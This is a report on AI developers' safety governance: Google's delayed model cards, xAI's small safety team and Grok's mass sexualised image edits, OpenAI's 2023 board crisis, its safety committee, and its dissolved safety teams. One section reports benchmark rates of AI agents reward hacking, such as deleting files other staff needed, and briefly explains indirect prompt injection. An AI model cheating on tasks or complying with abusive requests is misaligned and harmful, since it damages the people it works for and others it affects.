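Two years later, Google again used the word "experimental" to explain why a release had not followed its usual procedure. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no model card until 16 April. A fuller version followed at the end of that month. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety information about its major models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

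Google may have finished its safety tests before the release and published the model card late because it was slow to write them up. But outsiders couldn't check this during the weeks when people were already using the model. Google's publication practice had improved by November 2025, when it released the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day.

### How many people worked on safety at xAI

xAI had far less to cut. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as people using Grok, the company's chatbot, to build cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff. The number comes from two anonymous people. It matches the columnist Parmy Olson's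 count, although she and the Post may have relied on the same sources.

Several people connected with safety then left. Devin Kim, an engineer, says that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. He sued the company, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His account is so far only an allegation. In early December three more senior people announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety in the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, also cites an anonymous source who said that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting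 he held around that time. The timing suggests a connection, but Gold quotes none of the three on why they left.

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, also left xAI in February 2026 (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). By then half of the 12 founders had gone. Musk said he had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). He told the remaining staff in a meeting, "What matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026).

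Two former employees gave a bleaker account in The Verge article *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said that xAI had let its safety team go and kept little review of its models beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that for a long time engineers put changes into the live product without human review. Field also notes that Musk's new organisation chart did not mention a safety team, though the chart showed only four broad product areas. "Zero" is probably an exaggeration, since xAI was advertising new safety jobs that winter. The claim that xAI had very few safety staff is better supported, because the Post and CNN both reported it and it fits the AI Safety Index's later finding.

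It is less clear that competition was the reason xAI's safety team was small. Both of Field's sources described xAI as always trying to catch up with OpenAI, which resembles the pressure at Microsoft and Google. But one of them also said that Musk sees safety as a form of censorship, and a source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. With these views, Musk might have kept the team small even without any rivals.

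### Grok's measure of success

After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI trying to make Grok more popular. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to the chatbot. By this measure, ten minutes of flirting with the chatbot counts 20 times as much as a 30-second conversation in which someone gets a correct answer and leaves.

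Weeks later xAI released Ani, a sexualised, anime-style companion. Its instructions, which the Post obtained and verified, told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Other companions' instructions told them to keep a conversation going if it stalled. These documents are stronger evidence than the anonymous interviews because they show that xAI designed the companions to hold people's attention.

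Staff also noticed that by the summer of 2025 xAI had relaxed its rule against training Grok on sexual material. It had originally told several teams to skip such material so that the model would not learn to produce it. One person who worked on the image generator often saw users ask Grok to undress someone in a picture, and estimated that it complied about 90 per cent of the time. Herald Business, citing The Information, reports that two former employees said adult content made up more than half of Grok's traffic. If that is right, any effective restriction would also have reduced the company's main measure of success.

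Grok had already failed publicly in other ways. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* recounts that in May 2025 the chatbot brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a basketball team. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. The company published no safety report with the model, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). It took more than a month to produce a model card, longer than Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

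### The images of December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, the social network that Musk also owns. Anyone with an account could reply to a photograph, tag Grok and ask it to change the picture, and Grok would post the result publicly. From late December large numbers of people used this to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses without their consent. Some of the edited pictures appeared to show children.

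The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53 per cent of the images of people showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and that 2 per cent of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2 per cent includes images that were not sexualised, so it is compatible with the center's lower proportion. Both groups had to judge age and sexual content from the pictures, so their numbers are uncertain. But even if the center's estimate for children was ten times too high, Grok generated more than 2,000 such images.

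xAI's own acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people in a pornographic way. The company therefore had a clear rule, and it had months of warning that Grok was not following it. X's safety teams repeatedly told management that the AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. A post on X in June about Grok undressing women had more than 27 million views.

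X's safety teams were also badly placed to stop the images. They had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Their filters detected child abuse material mostly by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, which would not include a picture Grok had just created. In November, X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to The Information.

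Better safeguards were available. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan images for children and make the model more cautious when a child appears in one. The scan slows responses, uses more compute and sometimes leads the model to refuse a harmless request.

### How xAI and the regulators responded

On 1 January an xAI employee replied to a complaint, saying the team was looking into tighter safeguards. On 2 January Grok's account posted that xAI had identified "lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them. The chatbot generated that text in answer to users' prompts, so it is poor evidence of what xAI knew or was doing, though some readers took it for an admission by the company. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X removed some images and suspended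 some accounts.

About a week later, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and CNN's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) found signs of new safeguards. Critics said charging for the feature meant profiting from the abuse. X then announced that it would block edits putting real people into revealing clothing where such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that people in the United States could still make such edits in the app. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refused to produce anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixed any fault users found by manipulating it. The main complaint also covered images of children in underwear and sexual poses, which his statement about nudity did not address.

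India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok's safeguards, and Malaysia's communications regulator began an investigation. By early February, California's attorney general, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had opened investigations too. xAI advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse and protect children.

Grok's downloads rose during the scandal, averaging 72 per cent more per day between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. It also entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store, and Musk celebrated the rankings on X. Publicity from the scandal probably accounts for some of the increase, so executives who judged the image tools by downloads alone would have counted them as a success.

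### Cheating rates in December 2026

It would be easy to conclude from these cases that a company with a weak safety team builds badly behaved models. The security company Gray Swan published test results in December 2026 that only partly fit this idea. Its test measures reward hacking, which means that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to complete a task. For example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, across 25 scenarios. Some of the results are:

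| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 did badly, as one might expect from xAI's staffing, but a Google model did worse even though Google has many more safety staff. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by 55 percentage points, which is more than the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. Google's organisation alone cannot explain such a gap between two of its models. They may differ in size, training, or how much effort Google put into preventing this fault.

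The exact rates are uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a margin of error of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The companies' ranking also depends on the hazard tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document that it reads.

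## OpenAI's board since November 2023

At Microsoft, Google and xAI, executives decided when to launch, and safety staff could only try to persuade them. But OpenAI had a board of directors that was formally free to put safety ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left the board.

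### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, capped the returns investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to make money for investors, and OpenAI warned investors in writing to view their investment as something like a donation.

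Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had little formal power over the board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, explained this in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the courtroom, write that Microsoft could veto some transactions but did not have a majority on the board.

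The board could legally ignore investors, but OpenAI still needed them to pay for its compute and could not have kept training larger models for long without them. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that at the trial, OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a director in 2023, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, to show that the company's leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary.

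### What the directors knew about safety

The board had six members in November 2023. Three ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora.

Toner said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had made it hard for the board to oversee him. According to Silicon UK, she said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". She also said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has said that his ownership was temporary and gave him no financial interest in the fund.

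The ChatGPT example is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI launched the chatbot as a research preview and did not expect it to become a major product. But directors can't delay a product they don't know about, and Toner said at the trial that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

The more serious complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. According to a 2025 account by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that this body had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also describes evidence that Altman told Murati the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from joint review. When Murati checked with the company's top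 lawyer, he said he had not told Altman that.

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the joint safety board reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls it one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft first denied to The New York Times that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version, and that the joint board had approved the trials only afterwards.

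The India test is the best documented of these disputes because Microsoft admitted the central fact, but it does not show that Altman ordered or hid the test. The account of the three features is more directly relevant to his honesty, but it depends on Hagey's reporting. Nobody has linked either episode to an injury. Both episodes matter mainly because OpenAI's directors relied on the joint board to judge whether a model was ready, and Microsoft had gone ahead without it in India.

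### Five days in November

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner told the court that the process started when he contacted her. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than a single act. Murati supported part of this in recorded testimony, saying that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

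On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned the same day. Fortune (2023) reports that the directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors, and that Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, soon tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company.

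McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). On Monday employees sent the board a letter demanding that it resign and reinstate both men. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay.

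### Why the dismissal failed

The employees' threat to leave was credible because they could move to Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there, and the employees' letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. If they had moved, the board would have been left in control of a company with almost no employees.

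Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sums could be large. Josh Achiam, who joined in 2017 to do safety research, confirmed at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million by 2026. An engineer hoping to sell $1 million of shares in 2023 risked losing most of it if OpenAI collapsed. Employees risked little by signing the letter, since Microsoft was offering them jobs.

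Employees also had reasons other than money to sign the open letter. Some admired Altman, and others may have believed that the company would fall apart without him. Toner said that people who had terrible experiences with him were afraid to speak in case he stayed in power (Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*). Because nearly everyone was signing, the letter is a poor measure of what each employee thought.

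The board made all this worse by accusing Altman of a lack of candour without giving the staff any examples. They had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to check the accusation against him. Hagey reports that the directors were reluctant to reveal that Murati had supplied some of their evidence. They had a reason to protect her, but they had dismissed a popular chief executive on evidence they were unwilling to show. The directors might still have lost if they had prepared a written explanation and warned Microsoft in advance. We cannot tell from the events of 2023 how much of the outcome was due to investors' money and how much to a badly prepared decision.

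### Safety or trust?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It found that the old board dismissed Altman because of "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that the board had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

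Toner has said much the same about the motive, telling The Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust and not AI safety, as reported in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She had become notorious for saying that the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission". She explained that an OpenAI lawyer had been trying to intimidate the board. The remark was at least a fair reading of the nonprofit's duties, which were to humanity rather than to the company's survival.

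The directors therefore very probably did not act to stop a dangerous model, as the popular story claims. But their trust in the chief executive is hard to separate from safety when he is their main source of information about it. If he told directors that three features had passed review when only one had, they might reasonably lose confidence in him without thinking those features were dangerous.

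The review cannot settle whether Altman misled the board. OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the summary does not discuss Toner's specific allegations. According to the summary, the board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons, but that does not establish that the accusation was true. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had also joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. The jury's verdict in May 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because the case was about whether OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the charity. The jury found in their favour, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)).

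### A committee that can delay a launch

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In May the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman and at first could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman left the committee that September and that it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, were also members.

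The power to delay a model's release is more practical than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A committee can hold back one model for three weeks without asking anyone to choose sides, and the staff who built it keep their jobs and shares. The company also has a reason to answer the directors' questions, because the directors can withhold approval until it does.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates, rather than the committee, then makes the ordinary release decision by judging whether the safeguards are good enough. The committee can intervene afterwards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but this depends on it noticing a problem that the company's managers have missed or decided to accept.

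### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing its capped-profit company with an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so that it could raise money more easily. A separate nonprofit would concentrate on charity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, points out that this nonprofit would have had no explicit role in AI safety.

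The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, obtained a different outcome, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company along with a 26 per cent stake in it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions. The next table compares some of them with what outsiders had learned by September 2026, mostly from a compliance check by Not For Private Gain (2026).

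| Condition | Known by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | The foundation still held the special shares that carry this power |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI had not said which decisions count as safety and security |
| The committee belongs to the foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety-related actions | The contract was not public |
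| The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds | Kolter had testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serves only on the foundation's board | The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No staff dedicated to overseeing the company were publicly known |

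Delaware imposed similar terms. Weissman, a critic, nevertheless called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He was speaking before Kolter's testimony, but some of the terms do leave room for doubt. The foundation has to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its right to appoint directors, which lets the attorney general go to court but not veto the decision.

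The rule about considering only the mission requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but the foundation is itself a large shareholder. Not For Private Gain puts its stake at close to $200 billion, so a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 5 per cent would cost the foundation about $10 billion. A director could sincerely argue that this money would do more good than the delay.

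Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain says that two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

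Christiano's appointment that September reduced the overlap slightly. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings without voting. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

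### The delays Kolter described

For the committee's first year and a half, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had ever used its power. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had halted or changed a release. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

He did answer under oath on 12 May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models too. He said the company had not pushed back, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

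This is good evidence that the committee has some real power. Kolter was describing his own work and had an interest in making it look effective, but he would have risked a perjury charge by inventing the delays. The public has little basis for judging how important they were, because it does not know which models the committee delayed, whether the delays lasted days or months, what the committee was worried about, or whether the company changed anything.

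Kolter also spoke of requests, whereas the memorandum allows the committee to require safeguards. The difference doesn't matter as long as the company agrees to the requests. No public case shows what would happen if Altman refused one.

The launches OpenAI publicly held back in 2026 don't fill this gap. When it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributed the decision to researchers' concerns and quoted the head of safety systems, but didn't mention the committee. The committee may have been involved, but the delay is better evidence of what OpenAI's managers were willing to do than of the committee's role.

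The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs, so its lack of dedicated staff matters. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the committee relies on the company for test results and explanations of them, it has some of the old board's difficulty in knowing what it hasn't been told. Staff can at least try to reach the committee directly, as three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did when they wrote to it about their treatment (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

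### Investor pressure and the planned listing

Investors' money weakened OpenAI's board mostly through its effect on employees. Microsoft did not outvote the directors and had no legal means of reinstating Altman, but its job offer made it easy for employees to leave, and the prospect of selling their shares gave them a reason to want the old leadership back. The board also damaged its own position by explaining so little. Altman's return therefore does not prove, as critics often claim, that investors will defeat any board that tries to control an AI company.

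The later delays count against the strongest version of the claim, because OpenAI was raising money and competing for customers at the time. So does its decision to slow some of its training in August 2026. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* points out that OpenAI made that decision with a share listing approaching and Anthropic competing hard. But none of these decisions threatened investors as much as removing Altman had. A board may be able to delay a model for a few weeks but unable to stop the company's main business.

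Some of the conditions that defeated the old board remain. Employees still own valuable shares. According to Fortune (2025), the 2025 agreement lets Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI can more easily use other suppliers. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it must pay for whether or not a new model is ready.

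OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Musk's lawsuit had threatened the plan because he wanted the court to undo the restructuring. A listing could reduce the company's dependence on any single investor, and employees could sell their shares without waiting for a special sale. It would also make the financial cost of caution public, because the shares might fall within minutes of news that the committee had blocked a model.

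New shareholders would not automatically gain control of the board, because the foundation's special shares carry the right to choose directors and the foundation would have to consent to losing that right. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the committee's contract will survive the listing. Investors can read the rules for appointing directors in the company's charter, but the committee's power to approve safety decisions depends partly on the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

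## OpenAI's safety teams and the computing power promised to them

A board committee can hold back a finished model, but executives decide how many researchers and chips go into making models safe. In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about these resources when it set up its Superalignment team, which it closed ten months later. It has since closed two other teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also closed Preparedness, its team for testing models for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this.

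### Four years to solve alignment

Alignment means making a model do what its developers and users intend. In 2023 developers did this largely by asking people to rate a model's answers and training the model to give answers they rated highly. The method stops working if a model becomes so capable that people can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Leike said most of the existing alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

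The team planned to build an AI model that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge amount of compute. To train and trust such a model, the team would use other AI models to help judge work too hard for people to check. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for this work over four years.

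### What 20 per cent meant

The words "to date" meant that OpenAI had pledged a fixed amount of computing power, which would not grow as it bought more chips. The South China Morning Post left those words out of its report, which made the pledge look like a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would have over the four years.

Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 25,000 chips for four years, or 100,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). The pledge would then be 20,000 chip-years, or 5,000 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly. Suppose also that OpenAI keeps buying chips and its total compute triples every year.

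| Year | OpenAI's total, in chip-years | Pledged to superalignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 75,000 | 5,000 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 225,000 | 5,000 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 675,000 | 5,000 | 0.7% |

In this invented example, OpenAI would use a million chip-years over the four years and give 2 per cent of them to superalignment, while keeping its promise exactly. The share would fall in the same way at any company whose compute was growing fast.

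Growth alone can't explain a shortage in the first year, when the pledge is still worth a fifth of the total in this example. Leike said in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The lack of a schedule probably mattered more. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. In the example, a team given 1 per cent in the first year would have received 1,000 chip-years, a fifth of what an even schedule would have provided.

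OpenAI had also pledged the compute to a problem that it expected many teams to work on, so it could arguably have counted compute used for research outside the Superalignment team. Without an agreed definition of the pledge, neither the team nor the public could check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

### Refused requests

About six people told Kahn that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between those reviews. The sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team published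 experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The comparison with 20 per cent is limited evidence against OpenAI, because the pledge covered four years and an even schedule would have delivered only about 4 per cent in the ten months before OpenAI closed the team. The refusals are better evidence, because several people described them and Leike wrote under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Even so, most research teams want more chips than they get, so showing that OpenAI treated this team worse than others would require knowing how often it refused the others.

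Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then never returned to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which suggests that ordinary competition for chips caused it, rather than the crisis. On both accounts, the team got only the compute it could win in the normal budget process, despite the public promise.

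### Leike's resignation and the exit agreements

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike, by contrast, had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

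OpenAI closed the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. Leike knew the team's position better than almost anyone, but as a manager he had a stake in the budget he was complaining about. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's priorities when he quit in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

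Few people who left before Leike had been so blunt in public, perhaps partly because of OpenAI's exit agreements. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen one. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who didn't sign fairly quickly risked losing their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars, according to AllSides' summary of Vox's findings, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

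Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained documents containing such terms, and Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. The signatures show that he had the opportunity to know about the provision, but they don't prove that he lied, because an executive can sign a contract without reading every clause.

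On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their equity and would not. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company apologised, promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released former staff from existing clauses unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this released most past employees.

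A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Kahn's sources gave fear of losing equity as one reason for staying anonymous. Silence or a friendly farewell before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that someone was happy with OpenAI's approach to safety.

By that August, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April. He told Goldman, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that people seemed to be "individually giving up". He was counting from outside the company and left out staff working on the safety of existing products. He also acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work in other teams. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

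### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, its leader, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI absorbed the team into other departments. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reports that he thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He said he left partly because of constraints on what he could publish.

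OpenAI had created Mission Alignment a month earlier, under Joshua Achiam, to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist". TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which is misleading because seven people promoting a company's mission could hardly replace a technical research group several times the size. Closing their team is therefore poor evidence of a cut in alignment research.

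Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026. So had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Senior commercial staff were leaving too, so these departures may not all have been about safety. But high turnover makes it harder for staff to keep track of a company's commitments. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were very siloed, and that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

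### The dispute over Preparedness

According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams at the end of 2023. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on AI smarter than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up Preparedness to look for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

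The Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning in July 2024 and described the new role as bigger, although a person who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked much less prominent. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the internal Safety Advisory Group handled governance. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

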